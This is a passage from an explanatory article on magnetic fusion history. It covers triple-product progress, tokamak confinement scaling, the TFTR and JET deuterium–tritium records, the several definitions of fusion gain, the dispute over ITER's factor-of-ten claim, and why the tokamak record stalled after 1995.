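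Over the full 38 years the triple product kept pace with Moore's law, but not steadily. Two-thirds of the doublings after T-3 came in the first nine years, and for the last 17 years the triple product grew much more slowly than Moore's law would predict. *Unveiling the steady progress toward fusion energy gain*, an American Physical Society release about Wurzel's compilation, describes progress as rapid from the 1960s to the 1990s, but it was fastest in the 1970s.

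The 50 years before the Physics Magazine article make a poor match. They began in 1972, when the ST tokamak had reached a triple product of 2.4 × 10<sup>17</sup>. TFTR, which still held the tokamak record in 2022, reached about 3,300 times that value. Lasers had reached about 70,000 times the ST value by 2022, though a laser's triple product isn't strictly comparable with a tokamak's. ITER's *60 years of progress* makes a more modest claim of a 10,000-fold improvement in key performance parameters over 60 years, which would be one doubling every four and a half years.

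The Institute for Progress article objects to comparing the triple product with Moore's law. Chips already worked when Moore's law began, and each generation was a better product than the last. Young technologies usually have to improve much faster, because one that barely works is still barely useful when it gets twice as good. Edison's carbon-filament lamp lasted 14.5 hours in 1879, and some of his lamps lasted nearly 1,400 hours a year later. Marconi's radio range grew 370,000-fold in seven years. The power of fission reactors grew 20-million-fold between 1942 and 1954. By that standard the triple product rose slowly, and the article finds it more remarkable that governments kept funding fusion research.

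The article also contains the best reply to its objection. Edison and Marconi drew on decades of research into electricity, while fusion researchers had to discover how hot plasmas behave as they went along. The record looks better when judged as the growth of a new science, but that is a weaker claim than the one people usually take from the comparison with Moore's law.

### Density, then temperature

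Between T-3 and TFTR, the ion temperature rose 143-fold and the confinement time 93-fold, while the density rose only threefold. The triple-product records of 1978 and 1984, however, came mainly from higher density.

MIT's two Alcator machines were small tokamaks with very strong magnets. The record shot on Alcator A used a field of 8.7 tesla, against 2.5 tesla in T-3. A stronger field can hold a plasma at higher pressure, and the MIT group used this to make a plasma 67 times as dense as T-3's. The ions reached only 0.8 keV, half the temperature PLT had reached two years earlier and far below the ideal ignition temperature of 4.3 keV. The triple product still rose more than sevenfold from PLT to Alcator A.

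TFTR relied on high temperature instead. Its plasma had less than a quarter of the density × confinement time that Alcator C had reached 11 years earlier, but was almost 30 times hotter.

The early tokamaks heated their plasmas through electrical resistance, using the same current that helped to confine them. A plasma's resistance falls as it gets hotter, so this method becomes less effective at a few keV. To reach higher temperatures, physicists injected beams of fast neutral atoms, which cross the magnetic field and give up their energy in collisions, or sent in radio waves tuned to the motion of the particles. ITER dates the extensive use of such auxiliary heating to the medium-sized tokamaks of the 1980s.

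The more auxiliary heating physicists applied to a plasma, the faster its heat leaked out. In 1982 a West German group working on the ASDEX tokamak accidentally found a partial remedy. Above a certain heating power, turbulence near the plasma's edge died down and the heat stayed in roughly twice as long. They called this state the high-confinement mode, or H-mode. The plasma physicist Harold Furth said at a conference in 1984 that physicists still understood neither tokamaks nor H-mode well. In 1986 the TFTR team, also by accident, doubled the confinement time by cleaning the vessel unusually thoroughly. Other tokamaks soon reproduced both effects, but Japan's large tokamak, JT-60, could not reach H-mode until it was rebuilt as JT-60U.

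### How much came from size

Nobody could calculate how fast heat would leak from a tokamak, so research groups measured it on many machines and fitted a formula to the results. In a simple model where heat moves outward at random, the time it takes to escape rises with the square of the distance, so a tokamak with twice the radius should hold its heat about four times as long.

The standard formula today is a fit to H-mode plasmas from many tokamaks, which physicists drew up in 1998 to predict how ITER would perform:

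*τ*<sub>E</sub> = 0.0562 *I*<sup>0.93</sup> *B*<sup>0.15</sup> *n*<sup>0.41</sup> *P*<sup>−0.69</sup> *R*<sup>1.97</sup> *κ*<sup>0.78</sup> *ε*<sup>0.58</sup> *M*<sup>0.19</sup>

*I* is the plasma current in millions of amperes, *B* the magnetic field in tesla, *n* the electron density in units of 10<sup>19</sup> per cubic metre, *P* the heating power in megawatts, and *R* the radius of the ring in metres. *κ* measures how tall the plasma's cross-section is relative to its width, *ε* measures how thick the ring is relative to its radius, and *M* is the average mass of the fuel nuclei in units of the proton's mass. With ITER's design values (15 million amperes, 5.3 tesla, a 6.2-metre ring and 87 megawatts), the formula gives about 3.6 seconds, close to the 3.7 seconds that Wurzel and Hsu list.

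The formula shows what happens if a designer enlarges a tokamak and keeps its shape, field, density and temperature the same. The current it can safely carry grows in proportion to *R*. Together with the *R*<sup>1.97</sup>, this makes the confinement time rise as *R*<sup>2.9</sup> at constant heating power. The heating power is not constant, though, because the plasma's volume, and so its stored heat, grows as *R*<sup>3</sup>. The power needed is the stored heat divided by *τ*<sub>E</sub>. Substituting that for *P* gives

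*τ*<sub>E</sub> ∝ *R*<sup>2.9</sup> (*R*<sup>3</sup>/*τ*<sub>E</sub>)<sup>−0.69</sup>, and so *τ*<sub>E</sub> ∝ *R*<sup>2.7</sup>

Doubling the size therefore multiplies the confinement time by more than six.

T-3's ring had a radius of one metre and JET's is about three. Tripling the size lengthens confinement about 19-fold, so a one-metre copy of JET at the same field, density and temperature would have a confinement time of about 0.04 seconds instead of 0.8. Its triple product would be about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup>, close to Alcator A's. By this estimate, size contributed a factor of about 19 to the 30,000-fold rise from T-3 to JET, or about four of its 15 doublings.

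That understates the importance of size, because nobody could have run the small copy. It would need about 70 per cent of JET's heating power but have only a ninth of JET's wall area, so each square metre of wall would take six times as much heat. The large machines could reach 20 keV and beyond partly because they had enough wall area to withstand the heat.

The same algebra gives an even steeper dependence on the magnetic field, *B*<sup>3.5</sup>, but the forces on the magnets grow with the square of the field, and the coils of the time could not produce a much stronger field at JET's size. More heating power does not help either, because confinement time varies as the power to the −0.69. Doubling the power in a given machine, at fixed density, shortens the confinement time by 38 per cent and raises the plasma's pressure by only 24 per cent, so the triple product falls by nearly a quarter.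 TFTR's results are consistent with this. A shot in November 1994 took 40 megawatts of heating and had a triple product of 4.1 × 10<sup>20</sup>, while the record shot three months later took 17 megawatts. The two plasmas also differed in other ways, so the power explains only part of the gap.

The formula summarizes past experiments, so it could be wrong for a machine outside the range of the data. Fusion researchers could derive their target from Lawson's energy balance, but they had to extrapolate from those experiments to work out how to reach it.

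American spending on fusion rose from just under $24 million in 1967 to $316 million in 1977, partly because the 1973 oil embargo made new energy sources urgent, and peaked at $468.5 million in 1984. Worldwide spending in the early 1980s was nearly $1.3 billion a year. The money paid for some 300 research devices, including about 70 tokamaks. Three were much larger than the rest: TFTR, which produced its first plasma in 1982, JET, which followed six months later, and JT-60, which started in 1985. Their designers intended TFTR and JET to reach breakeven, and JT-60, which could not use tritium, to reach the equivalent in deuterium.

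### TFTR or JT-60U

ITER credits JT-60 with the highest triple product of any device. Wurzel and Hsu give the tokamak record to TFTR, and their best value for JT-60U, the rebuilt JT-60, is 5.6 × 10<sup>20</sup>, from 1998. The two sources define the energy confinement time differently.

The difference matters when a plasma is still heating up at the moment of measurement, as it often was in these machines' best shots. Some of the heating power then replaces lost heat, and the rest adds to the store. Let *W* be the stored heat, *P* the total heating power minus radiation, and d*W*/d*t* the rate at which the store is growing. The JET and JT-60 teams subtracted the growth:

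*τ*<sub>E</sub> = *W* / (*P* − d*W*/d*t*)

The TFTR team, like Lawson, did not:

*τ*<sub>E</sub>* = *W* / *P*

A plasma that stores 10 megajoules and receives 20 megawatts, 8 of which are still raising its temperature, has a confinement time of 0.83 seconds under the first definition and 0.5 seconds under the second. Its triple product is therefore two-thirds higher under the first.

Both definitions are sound. The first describes how well the magnetic field holds heat, which a designer wants to know when planning a machine that will run steadily. But anyone who uses it must also subtract the growth in stored energy from the heating power when calculating the gain, and then a gain of 1 no longer means that fusion power equals the heating power the fuel absorbs. Wurzel and Hsu chose the second so that a gain of 1 means the same on every magnetic machine, and they converted the published confinement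 times where necessary. The definitions agree when the plasma's temperature is constant, as a steady power plant would need, because the growth is then zero.

This conversion affects the values for both TFTR's record shot and JT-60U's best shots of 1996, so their order under the JT-60 definition depends on how fast each plasma was heating up when its team measured it.

JT-60U used only deuterium, but its result still counts because the triple product contains no reaction rate. A deuterium plasma can therefore set a record relevant to D–T reactors without producing appreciable fusion power. Similarly, JET achieved its best triple product of 1991 on 2 November, a week before its first shot with tritium, which reached less than half that value.

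The machine with the highest triple product may also be further from energy gain than its rivals. TFTR's record owes much to its ion temperature of 43 keV. Wurzel and Hsu note that a rising triple product should bring a rising gain between 10 and 30 keV, well below that temperature. JET's best D–T shot of 1997 had ions at 28 keV and a triple product of 4.7 × 10<sup>20</sup>, three-fifths of TFTR's. For an ideal uniform plasma, the energy balance gives the two shots almost the same fuel gain, about 0.6. JET's shot had the higher actual scientific gain, which is still the record for a tokamak.

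## 1991–1997: the first deuterium–tritium shots and the three energy gains

Most tokamak experiments run on pure deuterium, which behaves much like D–T as a plasma but fuses far more rarely. Using it avoids the radioactive tritium and most of the neutrons. Neutrons make the vessel radioactive, which is a problem because people have to go inside to change the equipment. In the 1990s only two tokamaks, JET and TFTR, used enough tritium to produce megawatts of fusion power.

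JET ran the first deuterium–tritium shots on 9 November 1991. The JET Team (1992), in *Fusion energy production from a deuterium-tritium plasma in the JET tokamak*, reports that it limited the experiment to about 0.2 grams of tritium and 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> neutrons so that workers could still enter the vessel for a planned rebuild. Two of the sixteen beam sources fired tritium into the plasma and the other fourteen fired deuterium. About 14 megawatts of heating produced 1.7 megawatts of fusion power, a scientific gain of 0.12.

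The gain was low partly because tritium made up only 11 per cent of the fuel. The fusion rate depends on the share of deuterium multiplied by the share of tritium, which is 0.25 for an equal mix and 0.10 for JET's. The JET Team calculated that, with the best mix, the same plasma would have produced about 5 megawatts and its best pure-deuterium shot, a week earlier, about 11. Eleven megawatts is only 74 per cent of the 14.9 megawatts of heating, but the team gave the deuterium shot a "nominal" gain of 1.14 because the JET definition of gain subtracts the power still warming the plasma from the heating power.

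TFTR used equal parts of deuterium and tritium. In May 1994 it reached a scientific gain of 0.28, its highest, and in November it produced 10.7 megawatts of fusion power from 40 megawatts of heating. It closed in April 1997, which left JET as the only machine able to use tritium.

By then JET had a plant for recycling tritium, so the laboratory could supply its experiments with the equivalent of 99 grams by repeatedly reprocessing the 20 grams it held. On 31 October 1997, a plasma heated with 25.7 megawatts, nearly all of it from beams, produced 16.1 megawatts of fusion power. Keilhacker, Gibson and colleagues (1998) report in *High Fusion Performance from Deuterium-Tritium Plasmas in JET* that the shot released 13.8 megajoules of fusion energy in all, less than a second's output at peak power. The shot set the tokamak record for scientific gain, at 0.63.

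The 1997 campaign also tested two assumptions behind the triple product. The first was that deuterium shots can predict D–T performance. Keilhacker and colleagues compared pairs of similar plasmas and found that D–T produced about 210 times as much fusion power as deuterium, as expected from reaction data. The second was that alpha particles heat the fuel, as Lawson's balance requires. The JET physicists varied the share of tritium in otherwise similar plasmas and measured the temperature of the electrons, which absorb most of the alphas' energy. With 1.3 megawatts of alpha heating, the central electron temperature rose by about 1.3 keV, in line with theory. Experiments on TFTR had shown the same effect earlier, at a lower gain.

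### The record triple product and the record gain

Neither TFTR nor JET got its best gain from the shot with the highest triple product. The table compares the actual gains, from Wurzel and Hsu, with the fuel gain calculated from the energy balance for a uniform plasma with an equal mix of deuterium and tritium at the same central temperature and density × confinement time.

| Shot | Ion temperature (keV) | Triple product (keV s per cubic metre) | Heating (MW) | Fusion power (MW) | Gain in the ideal balance | Actual scientific gain |
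|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JET, November 1991 | 18.8 | 2.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 14 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| TFTR, May 1994 | 44 | 5.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 34 | 9.3 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| TFTR, November 1994 | 36 | 4.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 40 | 10.7 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| TFTR, February 1995 | 43 | 7.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 17 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| JET, October 1997 | 28 | 4.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 26 | 16.1 | 0.6 | 0.63 |

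TFTR's record shot of February 1995 had a quarter of the gain of JET's best shot, although the ideal balance gives both the same gain. TFTR's hotter ions raised its triple product but did not help its ideal gain. Raising the ion temperature from 28 to 43 keV increases the heat stored in each particle by 54 per cent, but it increases the D–T reactivity by only about 30 per cent because the reactivity is already close to its maximum.

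The factor of four must come from something else. The best clue is TFTR's shot of May 1994, which had nearly the same central temperature and density as the record shot. If the two plasmas also had the same mix and shape, they should have produced similar fusion power, but the record shot produced less than a third as much. The record shot may have contained too little tritium. Its hot centre may also have been smaller, and it had half the beam power, so fewer fast beam particles would have fused while crossing the plasma. Wurzel and Hsu's compilation does not separate these causes, but the only other shot in the table that fell so far short of the ideal balance is JET's of 1991, which is known to have been short of tritium.

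The triple product omits all three causes. It uses the total density of fuel nuclei, regardless of how many are tritium, and takes every value from the centre of the plasma. A record triple product therefore does not show that the machine produced much fusion power.

### Why JET's gain is sometimes given as 0.95

JET's best plasma never reached a steady state. Its temperature levelled off, but its density, stored heat and fusion power kept rising until the pressure gradient near the edge became steep enough to set off instabilities. The control system then switched off the heating to limit the number of neutrons.

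Keilhacker and colleagues therefore refined the JET definition of gain by comparing the fusion power with the outside heating that would have held the plasma steady. Shortly before the end, fusion power was 14.2 megawatts and the plasma was losing 16.2 megawatts, of which the alphas were replacing 1.6. Outside heating would have had to supply the remaining 14.6 or so, and 14.2 divided by 14.6 is close to 1. They reported 0.95 ± 0.17. The same approach gives a triple product of 8.7 × 10<sup>20</sup>, above TFTR's record, though TFTR's value would also rise if calculated this way.

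The figure of 0.95 estimates the ratio the plasma would have reached if it had been held steady, which nobody managed to do. Keilhacker and colleagues acknowledged this. They thought that reaching a true ratio of 1 would take a significant improvement in confinement or reactivity if the plasma stayed transient, but only a modest one if physicists could overcome the instabilities.

### From the grid to the plasma and back

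Scientific gain is the ratio of fusion power to the heating power that reaches the plasma. An operator has to buy or generate electricity to produce that heating, and wants electricity back. Wurzel and Hsu define a gain at each stage of this loop.

Suppose a magnetic fusion plant uses 100 megawatts of its own electricity to run a plasma that produces 700 megawatts of fusion power. A fraction *η*<sub>E</sub> of the electricity reaches the plasma as heating, and the rest becomes waste heat in the equipment. Wurzel and Hsu take 0.7 as typical of magnetic fusion, so 70 megawatts reach the plasma. The fuel absorbs a fraction *η*<sub>abs</sub> of this, typically 0.9, or 63 megawatts, and the rest passes through or misses.

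The **fuel gain**, familiar from Lawson's energy balance, is fusion power divided by the heating the fuel absorbs. Here it is 700/63, or 11.

The **scientific gain** is fusion power divided by the heating delivered to the plasma or, in inertial fusion, to the target. Here it is 700/70, or 10. The two are related by the absorbed fraction:

*Q*<sub>sci</sub> = *η*<sub>abs</sub> × *Q*<sub>fuel</sub>

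In magnetic fusion the two gains differ by only about a tenth, and physicists often write *Q* for either. In laser fusion the fuel absorbs at most a few per cent of the laser energy, so the distinction is essential.

The **wall-plug gain** is fusion power divided by the electrical power used to run the device, so it counts the losses in the heating equipment:

*Q*<sub>wp</sub> = *η*<sub>E</sub> × *Q*<sub>sci</sub>

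In the example it is 700/100, or 7. Wurzel and Hsu recommend it for today's experiments, none of which generates electricity. They regard a wall-plug gain of 1, rather than scientific breakeven, as fusion's equivalent of the Wright brothers' first flight.

The 70 megawatts of heating also end up as heat, including the part that the fuel did not absorb, so the plant has 770 megawatts of heat to turn into electricity. A steam turbine converts a fraction *η*<sub>elec</sub>, about 0.4, which gives 308 megawatts of electricity. The plant uses 100 megawatts itself and can sell the remaining 208.

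The **engineering gain** is the electricity sold divided by the electricity fed back, or 2.08 in this case. Written in general form, the electricity generated is *η*<sub>elec</sub> times the heating plus the fusion power, and the heating is *η*<sub>E</sub> times the electricity fed back. Dividing by the electricity fed back and subtracting 1 for the plant's own use gives

*Q*<sub>eng</sub> = *η*<sub>elec</sub> × *η*<sub>E</sub> × (*Q*<sub>sci</sub> + 1) − 1

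The same plasma thus has gains of 11, 10, 7 and 2.1, each correct for its purpose. Scientific gain isolates the plasma physics, and Wurzel and Hsu consider it the better guide to the physics risk remaining in a design. Engineering gain is the closest of the four to what a power company cares about.

Some authors define engineering gain as all the electricity generated divided by the electricity fed back, without subtracting the plant's own use. Under that convention, the example plant has a gain of 3.08 and breakeven is 1, whereas breakeven is 0 under the convention used here. An "engineering gain of 1" may therefore describe a plant that generates just enough electricity to run itself or one that sells as much electricity as it uses.

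### How much gain a power plant needs

Net electricity begins where the engineering gain is 0. Setting it to 0 and solving for the scientific gain gives

*Q*<sub>sci</sub> = 1/(*η*<sub>elec</sub> × *η*<sub>E</sub>) − 1

With *η*<sub>elec</sub> at 0.4 and *η*<sub>E</sub> at 0.7, the plasma must reach a scientific gain of 2.6. With *η*<sub>E</sub> at 0.1, the value Wurzel and Hsu expect for laser fusion plants, it must reach 24. The same formula gives Lawson's gain of 2 if *η*<sub>elec</sub> is a third and *η*<sub>E</sub> is 1.

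A plant that generated only enough electricity to run itself would have none to sell. Wurzel and Hsu's rule of thumb is that practical fusion energy needs a wall-plug gain, *Q*<sub>sci</sub> × *η*<sub>E</sub>, of at least 10. With a steam turbine, that makes the engineering gain about 3, so the plant uses a quarter of its electricity and sells the rest. They stress that the real requirement depends on the price of electricity and the cost of the plant.

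The table applies these formulas to Wurzel and Hsu's typical efficiencies, with *η*<sub>elec</sub> at 0.4 throughout. Magneto-inertial fusion is a hybrid approach that compresses a plasma that already contains a magnetic field. In direct-drive laser fusion, the beams strike the fuel capsule itself. In indirect drive, which NIF uses, a metal can surrounds the capsule.

| Approach | *η*<sub>E</sub> | *η*<sub>abs</sub> | *Q*<sub>sci</sub> for net electricity | *Q*<sub>fuel</sub> for net electricity | *Q*<sub>sci</sub> for a wall-plug gain of 10 |
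|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 14 |
| Magneto-inertial | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 18 | 11 |
| Laser, direct drive | 0.1 | 0.06 | 24 | 400 | 100 |
| Laser, indirect drive | 0.1 | 0.009 | 24 | 2,700 | 100 |

Wurzel and Hsu round the magnetic requirement up to 20 because they cautiously assume that *η*<sub>E</sub> may be no better than 0.5. Their requirement for lasers is 100.

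A scientific gain of 1 is more than a third of what a tokamak needs for net electricity, but about a twenty-fourth of what a laser needs. The wall-plug gain is easier to compare between designs. Rearranging the formulas shows that net electricity begins at a wall-plug gain of 1/*η*<sub>elec</sub> − *η*<sub>E</sub>, which is 1.8 for a typical tokamak and 2.4 for a laser.

Wurzel and Hsu's value of 0.4 for the efficiency *η*<sub>elec</sub> also accounts for the energy released by the lithium reaction that breeds a D–T plant's tritium. This energy raises the heat output by about 15 per cent, depending on the design.

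### Net electricity below scientific breakeven

Under the formula, a plant can also sell electricity with a scientific gain below 1. For example, a plant might feed back 100 megawatts of electricity, of which 90 heat the plasma, and convert 95 per cent of the power leaving the plasma into electricity. At a scientific gain of 0.5, fusion adds 45 megawatts to the 90, so 135 leave the plasma and the plant recovers 128 as electricity. After feeding back 100, it sells 28, for an engineering gain of about 0.3.

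The plant recovers most of the heating power and reuses it, and the 45 megawatts of fusion power more than cover the 17 megawatts lost in the process. With a steam turbine instead of the 95 per cent efficient converter, the same plasma would return only 54 megawatts, about half the power needed to run the plant.

No heat engine comes near 95 per cent efficiency. A plant could approach that only by converting the energy of charged particles directly into electricity, but in D–T fusion neutrons carry away four-fifths of the energy. Fuels such as deuterium with helium-3 release nearly all their energy in charged particles, and Wurzel and Hsu suggest that direct conversion could then exceed 80 per cent, but those fuels need a far higher triple product. The claim that a machine can do without scientific breakeven violates no law of physics, but it depends entirely on two efficiencies that nobody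 has yet demonstrated together in a fusion plant.

### What JET drew from the grid

The typical efficiency of 0.7 for magnetic fusion describes a future plant. JET's efficiency was far lower, mainly because its copper magnets turned large amounts of electricity into heat whenever they were on. According to EUROfusion, JET used 700 to 800 megawatts during a pulse, equal to 1 or 2 per cent of Britain's electricity use. The record shot received 25.7 megawatts of heating, so *η*<sub>E</sub> was about 0.03 and the wall-plug gain was about 0.02.

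Supplying that much power was itself an engineering problem. According to *Football fever at JET*, an article from the Polish plasma physics institute IFPiLM, the grid supplied at most 575 megawatts. Two flywheels made up the difference. The grid's operators also told JET each day which times to avoid, such as half-time in a major football final, when millions of people switch on their kettles. According to New Power's *JET fusion site systems could be repurposed to offer grid inertia services*, each flywheel could deliver 2,600 megajoules at up to 400 megawatts, and an 8-megawatt motor drove it. The motor would need more than five minutes to replace that energy.

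Comparing power at one moment makes JET's performance look better than comparing energy over a whole pulse, because the magnets had to run for much longer than the fusion lasted. In the 1991 shots the current took about five seconds to build up, stayed level for ten and took ten more to die away, while the high-power phase lasted about two seconds. Bertolini, Mondino and Noll (1987), in a paper on JET's power supplies, put the energy needed for a pulse at 10,000 megajoules and the peak demand at more than 1,000 megawatts. If the 1997 shot needed as much, its fusion energy was a little over a thousandth of the energy supplied. All the D–T shots of 1997 together released 675 megajoules, about 7 per cent of the 10,000 megajoules given for a single pulse.

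Five numbers therefore describe one shot, and four of them can pass for its "gain" in a careless account:

| Measure of JET's record shot | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| JET's estimate for a steady plasma | 14.2 MW / about 14.6 MW | 0.95 |
| Fuel gain | 16.1 MW / 21.9 MW | 0.74 |
| Scientific gain | 16.1 MW / 25.7 MW | 0.63 |
| Wall-plug gain, by power | 16.1 MW / 700–800 MW | 0.02 |
| Wall-plug gain, by energy | 13.8 MJ / about 10,000 MJ | 0.001 |

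JET's heavy power use does not count against it as an experiment, because its designers wanted to study plasma, and superconducting magnets, which use much less power, would not have improved their results. But press accounts often blurred the difference between the power put into the plasma and the power supplied to the whole reactor. In November 1997 Physics World's *JET sets fusion record* described breakeven as the point where the power a reactor produces equals the power supplied to it. Years later Physics Today's *JET experiment aims to reach breakeven point in nuclear fusion* reported that Steve Cowley, whose laboratory ran JET, hoped it could be the first reactor to produce as much energy as it consumes. Even at scientific breakeven, JET would have drawn about 30 times as much electrical power as it produced in fusion. The European Commission described the measure correctly at the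 time, when CORDIS's *JET starts experiments with increased fusion power* compared fusion power with the power put into the plasma.

### The dispute over ITER's factor of ten

ITER, JET's much larger successor, is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a scientific gain of 10. Many people have taken this to mean that ITER will produce ten times as much power as it uses. Steven Krivit, a journalist who writes for the website New Energy Times, blamed ITER's representatives for the misunderstanding in a series of reports that ended with *The ITER Power Amplification Myth* (Krivit, 2017).

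Krivit points out that the 50 megawatts in the denominator cover only the heating that enters the plasma, and that the machine also needs electricity to generate that heating and to run its magnets, cooling and other systems. In *Appendix A — ITER Power Values* (2018), he adds that more than 100 fusion reactors have preceded ITER, that none produced more power than it consumed, and that ITER will not either. In his account, the physicists always had the narrower ratio in mind and never expected ITER to show that a complete reactor was feasible, but the public believed that it would.

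He has evidence for the last part. New Energy Times' *News Publications (Chronological)* lists press descriptions of ITER going back to 1996. In 1997 the New York Times described it as a project to demonstrate that fusion could be a commercially practical source of energy. The following year, a graph in New Scientist showed ITER's output as equal to what a working fusion power plant would need. The list shows that the mistake was common and lasted for years, but it cannot show who, if anyone, misled the reporters, since a journalist can drop the word "heating" on their own.

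The figure can be defended because ITER is an experiment. It will have no turbines and will sell no electricity, and its stated goal specifies that the 50 megawatts are for heating. It is meant to test whether a plasma that mostly heats itself behaves as physicists expect, and scientific gain is the right measure for that. At a gain of 10, the alpha particles, which carry a fifth of the fusion power, supply 100 megawatts of heating, twice as much as the outside systems. The amount of electricity used for magnets and cooling is irrelevant to that test. It also need not grow in proportion to fusion power, so it would be a smaller share of a larger plant's output. EUROfusion expects future reactors with superconducting magnets to use perhaps 200 to 300 megawatts of electricity and generate 1,000 to 2,000 megawatts.

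EUROfusion's range also allows a rough check of Krivit's claim. If ITER drew 200 to 300 megawatts of electricity while producing 500 megawatts of fusion power, its wall-plug gain would be between 1.7 and 2.5, enough to pass Wurzel and Hsu's Kitty Hawk test. But this gain compares heat with electricity. A steam turbine would turn ITER's 550 megawatts of heat into about 220 megawatts of electricity, near the low end of what the machine might draw, so the engineering gain of an ITER with turbines would be between −0.3 and 0.1. Krivit's claim is about right if "power" means electricity, and wrong if it means fusion heat compared with the electricity drawn.

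If only the heating equipment were counted, and it were 70 per cent efficient, it would need 71 megawatts of electricity and the formula would give ITER an engineering gain of 2.1. Including the power for the magnets and cooling changes the result from a plant that sells two-thirds of its electricity to one that roughly breaks even, so an engineering gain means little unless its author says which systems the recirculating power includes.

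Both sides can be right about the physics because their numbers measure different things, but Krivit has the stronger argument about the public presentation. A reader who is told of a tenfold gain, but not what it is measured against, can easily think of a power plant. Quoting a wall-plug gain of about 2 beside the scientific gain of 10 would have prevented most of the confusion, and the wall-plug figure would still have been a hundred times JET's.

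## 1995–2026: why the tokamak record stopped rising

TFTR's shot of February 1995 still has the highest triple product of any tokamak in Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 compilation, which covers results up to JET's last deuterium–tritium campaign in 2023. JT-60U came closest afterwards, in 1998, and no tokamak has reached a third of TFTR's value since then.

The table lists some notable shots since 1995 and projections for two tokamaks under construction. All the machines are tokamaks except Wendelstein 7-X, a stellarator in Germany.

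| Year | Machine | Ion temperature (keV) | Nuclei per cubic metre | Energy confinement time (s) | Triple product (keV s per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | TFTR | 43 | 6.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.28 | 7.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 1998 | JT-60U | 16.8 | 4.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.69 | 5.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 2016 | Alcator C-Mod | 2.5 | 5.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.054 | 7.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
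| 2017 | Wendelstein 7-X | 3.5 | 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.22 | 6.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| 2018 | EAST | 1.9 | 5.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.045 | 4.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 2021 | JET | 11 | 8.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.23 | 2.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 2023 | JET | 7 | 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.23 | 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 2027 | SPARC (projected) | 20 | 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.77 | 6.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| 2039 | ITER (projected) | 20 | 1 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 3.7 | 7.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

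ITER's projected value is 9.4 times TFTR's, a little over three doublings. At the average pace of 1957–1995, one doubling every 1.9 years, a tokamak would have reached that value in 2001. At the slower pace of 1978–1995, it would have taken until 2006. If ITER reaches it in 2039, the increase will have taken 44 years.

### The cost of a larger machine

Under the scaling law fitted to earlier tokamaks, JET enlarged to ITER's 6.2-metre radius would hold its heat about seven times as long at the same field, density and temperature. This would raise JET's best triple product to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, more than half of ITER's projected value.

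The laboratories began planning larger machines before they had finished the ones that set the records. *Project Genesis and Evolution* (Spears, Casci and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of ITER's engineering handbook, describes the designs that Europe, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States each had under way by 1983. The American machine would have had a radius of 3 metres and the Soviet one 6.3. All were meant to ignite, but nobody could be sure they would. According to one formula, the European design would have had 36 per cent more confinement than ignition required, and according to another, 9 per cent less.

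The United States had come close to starting even earlier. A 1980 law called for doubling the fusion budget, demonstrating engineering feasibility by the early 1990s and having a demonstration plant by the turn of the century. By the end of 1981 a team at Oak Ridge had a thorough outline design for a tokamak with a 5-metre radius and 200 to 400 megawatts of fusion power. But the administration had changed, the extra money never came, and nobody built the machine.

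The next tokamak, whose size is often blamed for the plateau, was too expensive for any one country's fusion budget, but a large economy could have afforded it. In 1998 ITER's designers estimated that construction would cost $7.2 billion, plus $1.2 billion for management and supporting research. Adjusted for inflation, that was about ten years of American fusion spending at its 1984 peak. The four partners insisted on keeping the right to build ITER alone if the others dropped out, and in 1999 Europe was still looking for a cheaper version that it might have to build by itself.

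### ITER's change of target

Gorbachev proposed the joint project to Reagan at their Geneva summit in November 1985, and design work began in 1988. The first joint concept had a radius of 6 metres. By 1998 the design had grown to 8.1 metres, because the partners wanted a machine that would very probably ignite.

Some American physicists doubted that ITER would perform as planned, and nobody could prove them wrong. Oil was also cheap, so few politicians worried about energy supplies. In October 1997, six months after TFTR closed, a federal advisory committee responded to large budget cuts by turning the American programme towards basic fusion science and planning only a small contribution to ITER.

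TFTR held the record, but its closure can't explain why the record stood for so long. JT-60U kept running for another decade and JET until the end of 2023, and neither beat the record.

In February 1998 the ITER partners, at the request of the United States, asked for a cheaper design. Their working group dropped ignition as a requirement and asked for a scientific gain of at least 10 instead. That allowed the designers, aiming to halve the direct cost, to cut the fusion power by about a factor of three and the radius to 6.2 metres. According to the scaling law, the smaller radius alone halves the confinement time.

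ITER isn't expected to ignite, even though its projected triple product is well above the ideal ignition value. Corrections for parabolic profiles and impurities together raise the central value needed for ignition to roughly 6 to 7 × 10<sup>21</sup>, and running at 20 keV rather than 14 raises it a little more.

The United States withdrew from the project in 1998 despite the cheaper design, and rejoined only in 2003. Before leaving, it had suggested that the partners consider several smaller machines, each for a different problem. A working group that included eight Americans replied unanimously in January 1999 that this would delay the key demonstration by ten years or more. Nobody can test that forecast, but the single machine has since fallen behind schedule by much more than ten years.

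Spears and colleagues conclude that aiming for ignition set fusion back by more than a decade, because the partners ended up in 1999 with a design much like the one Europe already had in 1988. The argument is persuasive, but it explains only part of the 44 years, because the partners approved the smaller design in 2001 and ITER is still not finished.

### From an approved design to 2039

The partners took until 2007 to choose a site, agree how to share the work and set up the ITER organisation. China, South Korea and India had joined by then. Construction began in 2010, with first plasma planned for 2018. In 2016 the ITER Council moved that date to 2025. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) sets out how the current plan, presented in 2024, differs from the one made in 2016:

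| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First plasma, or start of research | 2025 | 2034 |
| Deuterium fusion | about 2035 | 2035 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Deuterium–tritium operation | 2035 | 2039 |

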